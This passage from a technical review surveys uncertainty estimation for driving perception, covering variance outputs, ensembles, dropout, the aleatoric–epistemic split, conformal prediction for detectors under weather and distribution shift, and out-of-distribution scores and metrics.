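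In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how many false alarms result from lowering the confidence threshold to miss fewer objects. They used a method that offers guaranteed error rates and aimed to have YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, miss no more than 20% of objects. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses just under 20%, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, thresholds set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and reducing that to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to brake for. The car would also have to identify the conditions to choose a threshold, and the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from the camera image alone failed.

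## Estimating uncertainty and separating its causes

In May 2016 an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, causing the first fatal crash involving such a system. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, argue that the car might have avoided the trailer if its network had reported high uncertainty. Engineers would also have wanted to know whether the uncertainty was aleatoric, which would call for another sensor, or epistemic, which would call for more images of crossing trailers. Recalibration cannot distinguish the two, because it only replaces one score with another.

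### Predicting a variance

A network that estimates distance normally outputs one number, μ. Engineers can add a second output, the variance σ², which says how far the true distance *y* is likely to be from μ. Nobody has to label the training images with the right variance, because the network can learn it from the loss

(*y* − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises errors less when the predicted variance is large, and the second term increases with the variance. If the network's estimate is off by 2 metres, the loss is 2.0 for a predicted standard deviation of 1 metre, 1.2 for 2 metres and 1.5 for 4 metres. The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error. In practice the network outputs ln σ², which avoids dividing by zero. Kendall and Gal found that the extra output adds negligible computing time.

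This loss can stop a network from learning the hard cases. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, point out that the gradient, which determines how strongly each training example changes μ, is (μ − *y*)/σ². An example with an error of 0.1 metres and a matching σ has a gradient of size 10, while one with an error of 2 metres and a matching σ has a gradient of only 0.5. The network therefore keeps improving on the examples it already predicts well and treats the rest as noise. In their demonstration, a network trained with this loss still had not fitted a simple sine wave after 10 million updates, whereas one trained with ordinary squared error fitted it in 100,000. On a dataset of moving objects, the examples treated as noise were the most important ones, in which objects interacted.

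Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ<sup>2β</sup>, which is treated as a constant during the update. With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the gradient with respect to μ is the same as under squared error. A β of 0.5 generally gave the best compromise.

### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Each network sees all the training data but starts from different random weights and takes the examples in a different order. (Giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.) In use, every network processes the same image. For classes, the ensemble averages their probabilities.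 For distances, it averages their means, and its variance is

average of the σ² values + variance of the μ values

If one network predicts 38 metres and another 42, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the combined estimate is 40 metres with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 metres. The 4 comes from the difference between the two predictions, and researchers usually treat it as the epistemic part of the variance.

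An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation of one, though the networks can run in parallel. They share their training data and often their design, so they can all make the same mistake. Disagreement is a useful warning when only three of five detectors find a pedestrian, but there is no disagreement to signal the error when all five miss her.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. If engineers leave it on in use and run the same image many times, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers measures the uncertainty. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs with a fifth of the units off. Their network took 150 milliseconds per image, and they report that 50 runs often meant a fifty-fold slow-down, or 7.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h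 covers about 100 metres in that time. Hardware has improved since 2017, but the relative slow-down has not changed. Putting dropout only in the last few layers and repeating just those takes less computation.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance, whereas a sensible estimate of what a model doesn't know has to depend on its training data. *Bayesian deep learning of affordances from RGB images* (2021) adds that ensembles are preferable in practice because every member has been optimised, whereas a few networks randomly thinned by dropout may all be poor.

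### Estimates from a single pass

Evidential deep learning is designed to get the same information from one run of one network. An evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution instead of class probabilities. This distribution describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) mean that every probability of "pedestrian" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, while (50, 50) means that the probability is almost certainly close to one half. Both give an average of 50%, but only the first indicates that the network lacks evidence about the probability.

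Evidential deep learning is weak at teaching a network to separate the causes of uncertainty. A training label identifies an object as a pedestrian but gives no target for how widely the plausible probabilities should be spread, so the spread depends heavily on a penalty term that the engineer chooses. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) report in *Position* that recent analyses find the resulting estimates meaningful only relative to one another. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that where these methods work on practical tasks, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. Adding a proper treatment of model uncertainty helps, but it requires the extra computation that the method was meant to avoid.

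The Mahalanobis method uses a network's features, the internal numbers into which it converts an image, rather than its answer. It summarises the features of the training images as a set of bell-shaped clusters and measures how far a new image's features lie from them. This needs little computation beyond a single pass through the network, although the standard version also perturbs the input slightly. A large distance suggests that the image is unfamiliar, but a small one does not show whether a familiar-looking image is blurred or ambiguous.

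### Splitting the total

For class probabilities, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. Given several models, or several dropout runs, the entropy of the averaged probabilities splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

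The expected entropy is the average of the individual models' entropies. The mutual information is the rest of the total entropy, and it measures how much the models disagree. Researchers usually interpret the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose that two models look at a shape by the road, which is either a pedestrian or a signpost.

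| Model 1: pedestrian | Model 2: pedestrian | Total (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The averaged probability is 50% in every row, so a planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish the rows. In the top row, both models assign about equal probability to the two possibilities, and a closer look or a radar reading might resolve the ambiguity. In the middle row, the models make opposite predictions with near certainty, so at least one is badly wrong, which suggests that the training data did not adequately cover this shape.

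Kendall and Gal's results fit this reading well. They trained a depth-estimating network on a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D dataset. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the network trained on the full dataset on indoor scenes from another dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance was still 0.46. Another of their findings fits less neatly, because a network that modelled only one kind of uncertainty ranked pixels in much the same order as a network that modelled only the other. Each measure may have included some of the uncertainty that the network didn't model separately.

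### Testing whether the parts differ

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the split on a much larger scale. They implemented 19 methods and ran 18 of them on ImageNet, all on the same ResNet-50 network. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can divide. For each of these, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images in much the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones).

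Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also scarce in ImageNet's training data, so a model should be unsure of them for both reasons. But the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. The formula probably also contributes to the correlation. The two parts cannot be negative and they add up to the total, so when the total is close to zero, as it is on an easy image, both parts must be too.

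They then tested each kind of estimate on a task it should suit. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared the estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed clean photographs with artificially damaged ones and measured how often a damaged image got a higher uncertainty than a clean one. The Mahalanobis method did best on this test and was unrelated to the annotators' disagreement. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy of an ordinary classifier, and the researchers consider pairing the two a promising way to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately.

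Two measures must have a low correlation to be separate, but that doesn't show that either is right, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with entropy. The Mahalanobis method had also been tuned on the same types of damage, at the same severity, as the test images, and it lost its lead at the next higher severity.

For an engineer who only wants to know which outputs to double-check, the most useful result may be that the elaborate methods added little. Most came within 0.014 of an ordinary network at ranking wrong answers above right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evidential methods did better, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared at similar accuracy. The ranking also held up as the researchers damaged the images until accuracy fell below 25%. However, the order of the methods changed substantially on nine of thirteen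 tasks when the dataset was CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures on which many uncertainty methods are first tested.

### Agreement without knowledge

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can fail when models share the same error. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that wiggles sharply on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks all smoothed over the wiggles. Their disagreement was small because they made the same error, and their variance outputs grew to cover that error because it was large. The ensemble therefore gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty in a region where the data had almost no noise and the predictions were wrong. Similarly, if every network places pedestrians 2 metres too close and the real noise has a variance of 1, the networks will learn to output a variance of 2² + 1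 = 5, all of it labelled aleatoric. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no such method can measure epistemic uncertainty completely, because none has access to the truth that would reveal the models' shared error.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, conflicts with its usual measure, mutual information. For example, all training images might come from daytime, and whether a certain shape at night is a person or a bollard might depend on a fact that no daytime image reveals. A model that knew this fact would be certain, so by the usual measure all the uncertainty is epistemic. Yet a million more daytime images would not reduce it, while a single labelled night image would remove it.

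Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only different data would. Kendall and Gal's results offer weak evidence of the second part. When they trained a network to label street scenes and tested it indoors, its epistemic variance was 10.9 (in thousandths) after training on a quarter of the street images and 11.8 after training on all of them. But when they tested their depth network on the same indoor dataset, its epistemic variance fell from 15.0 to 4.87 with more outdoor training data, so more data of the wrong kind can sometimes reduce epistemic uncertainty.

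Ensembles do not reliably detect the second part either. In a noisy version of Young's problem, half the models should predict 90% and half 10%, which gives a mutual information of 0.53 bits (the bottom row of the table above). Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated cases of the problem. Their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end, because every network had learned to predict 50% as the best hedge. A 50% score is perfectly calibrated here, so a reliability diagram would not reveal the problem.

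Most ensembles in vision are trained on one fixed dataset, and nothing in training forces the networks to agree on inputs unlike that data. Young shows that, in a simple linear model of this case, the variance between networks is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling the scale therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty, although the networks have learned no more or less from the data. Real ensembles are less extreme than this model, so high disagreement is worth investigating, but low disagreement is only weak evidence that the network can recognize the input.

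### What to keep of the distinction

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), consider two models that are each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of explanations still possible, because only two are left. They also argue that whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on when one asks. Their example is a chatbot that can ask the user another question, but the same applies to a moving car, since the grain that hides a coat at 40 metres may not matter at 25.

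Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two categories. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action in a given decision. This equals the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss. For a planner, it may be neither. Suppose the loss is 100 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for braking needlessly. At a 50% chance of a pedestrian, the car should brake, and the expected loss is 0.5. At a 1% chance, braking and driving on both have an expected loss of about 1. The planner's uncertainty is therefore about twice as high at 1% as at 50%, where entropy peaks.

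On their account, reducible uncertainty is how much this expected loss would fall after collecting particular new data, so anyone who uses the term has to say which data. Mutual information only estimates that reduction. In simple simulations where they could calculate the true value, the estimate was often far off when the model had seen few examples.

The same paper also contains one of the better arguments for keeping the distinction. Engineers often have more images than they can label, and choosing those with the highest mutual information produced more accurate models than choosing those with the highest total entropy. A badly blurred image can have high total entropy, but a network would learn little from its label. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information works here because it tracks how much the model would learn from the next few labels, even though it predicts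 the long-run gain poorly.

The distinction also shows how well supported a probability is, which the probability alone cannot. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from little data. The paper accepts that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide at once. This applies to a planner with a second left to brake, but the source can still matter to an engineer who reviews the drive afterwards. Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep both terms, provided that authors define them precisely.

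In perception systems, it seems useful to call uncertainty "aleatoric" if an engineer hopes to reduce it with a better sensor, and "epistemic" if they hope to reduce it with more varied training images. An ensemble's estimates of the two are only weak evidence of which fix would work. The surest test is to try one and measure the result on held-out data.

### Use in applications

For a long time, few vision applications used any of these methods. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) examined 16 published applications, including pedestrian tracking, drone obstacle avoidance and the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Fifteen did not estimate uncertainty. The other, a breast-cancer detector, averaged three networks to improve accuracy but did not report their disagreement, which could have helped a doctor decide which scans to look at again.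 Valdenegro-Toro chose the applications partly for their popularity and social importance, so the sample does not show how common the omission was across the field. He considered the extra computation the biggest barrier to estimating uncertainty, and recommended that all vision applications use only methods with calibrated epistemic uncertainty. The results of Mucsányi and colleagues and of Young make it doubtful that any current method meets that standard.

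Research interest has grown a great deal since then. Kirchhof and colleagues counted nearly one new preprint a day in 2024 on the two kinds of uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues put the combined citations of the most prominent methods at almost 40,000 and say these methods are increasingly used in safety-critical applications. But citations and preprints measure research activity, and a company that cites ensembles in a paper may still deploy a single network. It is an open question whether deployed vision systems now estimate their uncertainty more often than Valdenegro-Toro's 16 did.

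## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

The uncertainty estimates described so far come without a guarantee. The members of an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer, and a recalibrated score can stop matching the error rate when conditions change. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, turns any estimate into a set of answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that is guaranteed to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, or at whatever rate the engineer chooses. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, but only if new images come from the same source as the engineer's calibration images, which is often not the case on the road.

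### Building a set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a classifier it has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each image the score *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true class. A high score means that the network did badly.
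3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold *q*, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, include every class for which 1 − *p* is at most *q*.

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the engineer takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network assigns an image probabilities of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.30 for cyclist, 0.10 for pole and 0.05 for other, the set contains pedestrian and cyclist.

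Low error rates require many calibration images. The engineer needs at least 99 for a 1% error rate and at least 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the only valid set is the one that lists every class.

The proof requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the data are reordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the 99 calibration scores and the new image's score for its true class are 100 numbers in random order, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true class exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal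 Prediction*, prove that in general, coverage is exactly *k*/(*n* + 1) if no scores are tied.

The guarantee holds for any network. If the network's probabilities were random noise, the sets would still have 90% coverage, but they would be too large to use. The score therefore determines how useful the sets are. For distances, the score can be the size of the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the threshold on this score is 2.1, a prediction of 40 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre becomes an interval from 37.9 to 42.1 metres. This method corrects standard deviations that are all too small by the same factor, but it helps little if the network predicts the smallest standard deviations where its errors are largest.

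The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and she has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent images, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration images, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so true coverage could easily be 86%. With 1,000 images, it is usually between 88% and 92%. If a company installs one threshold in every car, any shortfall will be the same in all of them, so it has a reason to calibrate for slightly more coverage than it needs.

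### Sets for object detectors

An image with eight pedestrians is not simply right or wrong, because a detector can find six of them. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, replaces the yes-or-no error with a loss, such as the share of objects missed. The loss must have a maximum *B* and must never rise as the output becomes more inclusive. The engineer picks the least inclusive setting for which

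(sum of the calibration losses + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

In effect, the rule counts the unseen image as a total failure. With 1,000 calibration images, a 10% limit on expected loss and a maximum loss of 1, the average calibration loss can be at most 9.91%.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to detectors in two steps. They first choose a confidence threshold low enough that the detector rarely keeps fewer boxes than there are objects. They then choose a margin to add around every box and a probability cut-off for its set of classes, each with its own allowed error rate. During calibration, an algorithm pairs every real object with the nearest remaining box. A missed pedestrian therefore still affects the margin, which has to extend some other box far enough to reach her.

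The margin depends on a confidence threshold chosen from the same images, which would break the symmetry that the proof needs. To avoid this, the researchers compute two thresholds, one that counts the unseen image as a total failure and one that counts it as a success. The detector runs with the first, more cautious threshold, and the researchers use the second only to calibrate the margin and the class sets. Their theorem keeps the expected position loss and the expected class loss within their budgets, and the sum of the two budgets limits the larger of the two losses. The engineer must set the budgets before looking at the calibration data.

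The theorem assumes independent images from one source and losses that never rise as the settings become more inclusive. The second assumption can fail because a lower confidence threshold admits new boxes, and the algorithm may then match an object to a worse box. Andéol and colleagues replace the losses with upper bounds that meet this assumption, which makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

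They tested the method on the 5,000 COCO validation images, using half for calibration and half for testing. The budgets were 2% for confidence and 5% each for position and class. The measured losses stayed within these budgets or went over by about a tenth of a percentage point, which chance can explain. For DETR, a detection transformer, the size of the output depended heavily on what "nearest box" meant:

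| Nearest box judged by | Boxes per image | Box sides multiplied by | Classes per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class probability | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| A mixture of both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

These rules can give boxes only 6% longer on each side, or about one class per box, but none gave both. The mixture is the most usable, though a planner could do little with nearly nine classes for one object. The researchers also point out that the guarantee does not limit false alarms.

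The 6% figure comes from a lenient definition of position loss, the average share of an object's area that lies outside its box. A 5% limit on this loss allows every box to cut off a twentieth of its object, or one object in twenty to lie entirely outside its box. When the researchers required boxes to contain whole objects, the best result lengthened the sides by 58%.

For YOLOv8x, the published boxes were much larger than those Taylor and colleagues got, and they suspect a software bug. In one configuration, their boxes had sides stretched by a factor of 1.24, compared with 4.54 in the original, although the number of boxes and the class sets nearly matched. They found that the official code misplaces boxes when it processes several images of different sizes together. Average precision was 45.1% with one image at a time and 10.7% with eight. When they repeated the configuration with eight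 at a time, on a smaller set of images, the stretch rose to 4.70. If they are right, the original experiment met its error budgets with boxes in the wrong places, and the only symptom was their size, so correct coverage is not evidence that a detector works well.

### Average coverage and coverage at night

Coverage, like calibration, can be correct on average but too low for some kinds of images, such as those taken at night. If 90% prediction sets contain the true class in 780 of 800 daytime images and 120 of 200 night images, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 97.5% by day and 60% at night. This happens because the same threshold is used for every image, and it lets more classes than necessary into the sets for easy images and too few into the sets for hard ones.

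Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every possible input, which statisticians call conditional coverage. No method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for each group they care about, for example by using only night images to set the threshold for night images. Each group then needs enough calibration images, and the car's software has to identify which group the current image belongs to.

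Separate thresholds for each class avoid this last problem. The system tests "pedestrian" against the pedestrian threshold and "cyclist" against the cyclist threshold, and keeps each class that passes. This guarantees coverage among real pedestrians, however rare they are in the data. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) does the same for box positions. It also divides the allowed error rate among the four sides of a box, so a 10% rate for the whole box leaves 2.5% for each side.

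Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. If half the sets list every class, they always contain the true class, so the other half need to contain it only 80% of the time for the overall average to reach 90%. A planner is most likely to act on the small sets, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size.

### Shifting data and video

A change in the data breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. In fog, the true class tends to get a lower probability, so its score ranks near the top too often.

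If the engineer knows how the mix of images has changed, she can reweight the calibration scores. For example, if dusk images make up 10% of her calibration set but half of the images the car sees on the road, each dusk image gets a weight of 5 and each other image a weight of 0.56. This restores the guarantee only if the relation between images and labels is unchanged. Reweighting cannot correct for fog if no calibration image contains fog.

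For less tidy changes, Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower bound on coverage:

1 − α − 2 Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* ε<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the normalised weight of calibration image *i*, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> measures how far its distribution is from that of the new image, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If all the weights are equal and every distance is 0.05, a 90% coverage target guarantees only about 80% coverage. Nobody knows the distances in practice, so the bound is mainly useful as a reason to give recent images more weight.

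*When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes generating the missing calibration data. The planner observes a condition such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic examples for that condition. The method worked in a simulator, but the guarantee on a real road would depend on how realistic the examples are.

Video is a problem even when conditions stay the same, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ninety-nine consecutive frames of one street contain little more information than a single frame, so a threshold based on them may be far from the correct value. Errors also cluster in consecutive frames. Over 30 seconds of video, 90% coverage allows three seconds of uninterrupted misses, but in the dusk example, braking cannot prevent a collision if it is delayed by more than 1.4 seconds.

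Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the error rate as the data arrive. After each prediction, their method updates the working error rate α<sub>*t*</sub>:

α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>*t*</sub>)

The term err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.0045, which enlarges the next sets, and a success raises it by 0.0005. If α<sub>*t*</sub> starts at the target, then after *T* predictions the share of misses is within 181/*T* of 10% for any sequence of data. At 30 frames a second, this bound shrinks to one percentage point in about ten minutes. A step ten times as large shortens that to about a minute but makes the sets fluctuate more.

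This guarantee covers only the average error over the whole stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. Nine sets that list every class, followed by an empty one, would meet a 10% error target. Later variants adjust the step size or combine several versions of the method. But *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that any set built before the true outcome is known can still be almost certain to miss it after a sudden change.

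The method also needs the true answer after every prediction, which is rarely available in a moving car. Depth is a partial exception, because a slower sensor can supply the true distances a little later. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the update to other bounded losses and tested it on depth estimates from road video. Their intervals were meant to contain the true depth of 80% of the pixels, and over 2,000 test frames they contained 80.00%. However, the intervals averaged 18 metres wide across the whole image, and an interval that wide would not help a planner decide whether to brake for someone 40 metres away.

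### Thresholds for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues set a separate YOLOv8x confidence threshold for each weather condition. They use the first step of Andéol and colleagues' procedure, but with a stricter loss, which is the share of real objects in an image that no sufficiently confident box matches. Their bad-weather dataset, DAWN, has 256 usable fog images. With half of those images used for calibration and an allowed average miss rate of 20%, the threshold must keep the average miss rate on that half at or below 19.4%.

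This guarantee assumes that the car knows the weather category and that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images in that category. The tests nearly ensured the second condition because the researchers split each category at random, keeping near-duplicate frames together. Images of fog taken on an unfamiliar road with a different camera might not meet that condition. Between 11% and 18% of the objects matched no box even at the lowest score the researchers kept, so every possible threshold would have missed more than 10% of objects.

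Because a fixed miss budget led to so many false alarms at night, Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user choose the trade-off directly. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability *p* of being real, keeping it costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ*p*. The system should therefore keep the box when

*p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

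At λ = 10 the cut-off is 9.1%, and at λ = 100 it is about 1%. A second model estimates *p* from the detector's outputs for each box, so the car no longer needs to recognise the weather. The researchers trained this model on 21,831 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving footage.

The new rule does not yet have a guaranteed miss rate. Taylor and colleagues plan to restore one by applying conformal risk control to λ, which would again require calibration images for each condition. Until then the rule depends on *p* being calibrated, and *p* was not calibrated in the DAWN fog images. Among boxes near the 9.1% cut-off, 17% were real, so in fog the rule probably discards some boxes that should be kept under the user's setting.

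## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

An object detector trained to label pedestrians, cyclists and cars has no label for a deer. It may overlook a deer crossing the road or, as *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) points out, draw a box around it and give it one of the known labels, often with high confidence. A prediction set does not help, because every label it could contain is wrong. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). They have therefore looked for scores that show how unfamiliar an input is, so that the system can set it aside instead of labelling it.

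### What counts as unfamiliar

The deer belongs to a class that was not in the training data. Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for a known class with a changed appearance, such as a car under a layer of snow, and for a corrupted image, such as one taken through a cracked lens. The network should reject the deer because no label fits it, but it should still recognise the snow-covered car because the planner has to account for it. The right response to a corrupted image depends on the damage. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a network should not try to cope with every change in appearance, because some changes make the task impossible.

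A method that makes a network better at detecting new classes can make it worse in other ways. Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied it to a small image classifier. The network got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that outlier exposure is the best method on standard benchmarks but performs poorly in larger tests.

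Most published tests use inputs from classes absent from the training data, but safety engineers may define unfamiliar inputs by operating conditions instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign seen by a car developed for the European market. A test result therefore means little unless the test's designers state what they counted as unfamiliar.

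### Four common scores

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) scores need only a trained network and its training images. A score *s*(*x*) should be high for inputs that resemble the training data, and the system rejects any input that scores below a threshold.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the network's ordinary confidence in its top class. The network produces a raw output *z<sub>k</sub>*, called a logit, for each class *k* and converts the logits into probabilities:

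*s*<sub>MSP</sub> = max<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*, where *p<sub>k</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

This conversion discards the overall size of the logits. The energy score keeps it:

*s*<sub>energy</sub> = ln Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup>

Logits of 8, 4 and 4 give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.96, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −2. Their energy scores are 8.04 and 2.04. If unfamiliar objects tend to produce small logits, the energy score can therefore help detect them in cases where MSP is the same.

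The Mahalanobis method, described earlier, can be applied to the features *f* from which the network's last layer computes the logits. For each class *c*, an engineer calculates the mean feature vector μ<sub>*c*</sub> of the training images, along with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score is the negative distance to the nearest class:

*s*<sub>Mahalanobis</sub> = −min<sub>*c*</sub> (*f* − μ<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − μ<sub>*c*</sub>)

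The matrix Σ<sup>−1</sup> scales each difference according to how much the training features vary in that direction. A difference of 3 adds 9 to the distance if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3.

The nearest-neighbour score does not assume that each class forms a single cluster. It is the negative distance to the *k*-th closest training image in feature space:

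*s*<sub>kNN</sub> = −‖*f* − *f*<sub>(*k*)</sub>‖

In exchange, the system has to store the features of many training images and search them for every new input.

An object detector needs a score for each box. A box may include background or cut off part of the object, which makes the features less reliable.

### Measuring an OOD detector

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones. Because "positive" here means familiar, a false positive is a missed detection rather than a false alarm.

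A score can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR@95. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested OOD scores on images from a food-sorting machine, with foreign objects such as stones and glass as the unfamiliar inputs. The nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 92.5%, yet 34% of the foreign objects passed at the threshold that accepts 95% of good product. Because a factory cannot usually afford to throw away the other 5%, the researchers recommend also reporting the rate at 99%, where 58% of the foreign objects passed.

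Neither measure takes account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and an OOD detector catches 80% of those frames while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. Its FPR@95 is 20%, which would be a good result on most of the harder benchmarks. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary frames, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

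80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%

At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames last just under an hour, so the car would receive about three false alarms every two seconds. For half the alarms to be real while the detector still caught the same share of unfamiliar frames, it could flag only about 0.08% of ordinary frames, roughly one-sixtieth as many.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends a measure based on precision (the share of alarms that are real) when unfamiliar inputs are rare. But precision depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test set. The same detector would have a precision of 94% if half the test frames were unfamiliar. To estimate its precision on the road, an engineer would need to know the proportion of unfamiliar frames there, which is usually unknown.

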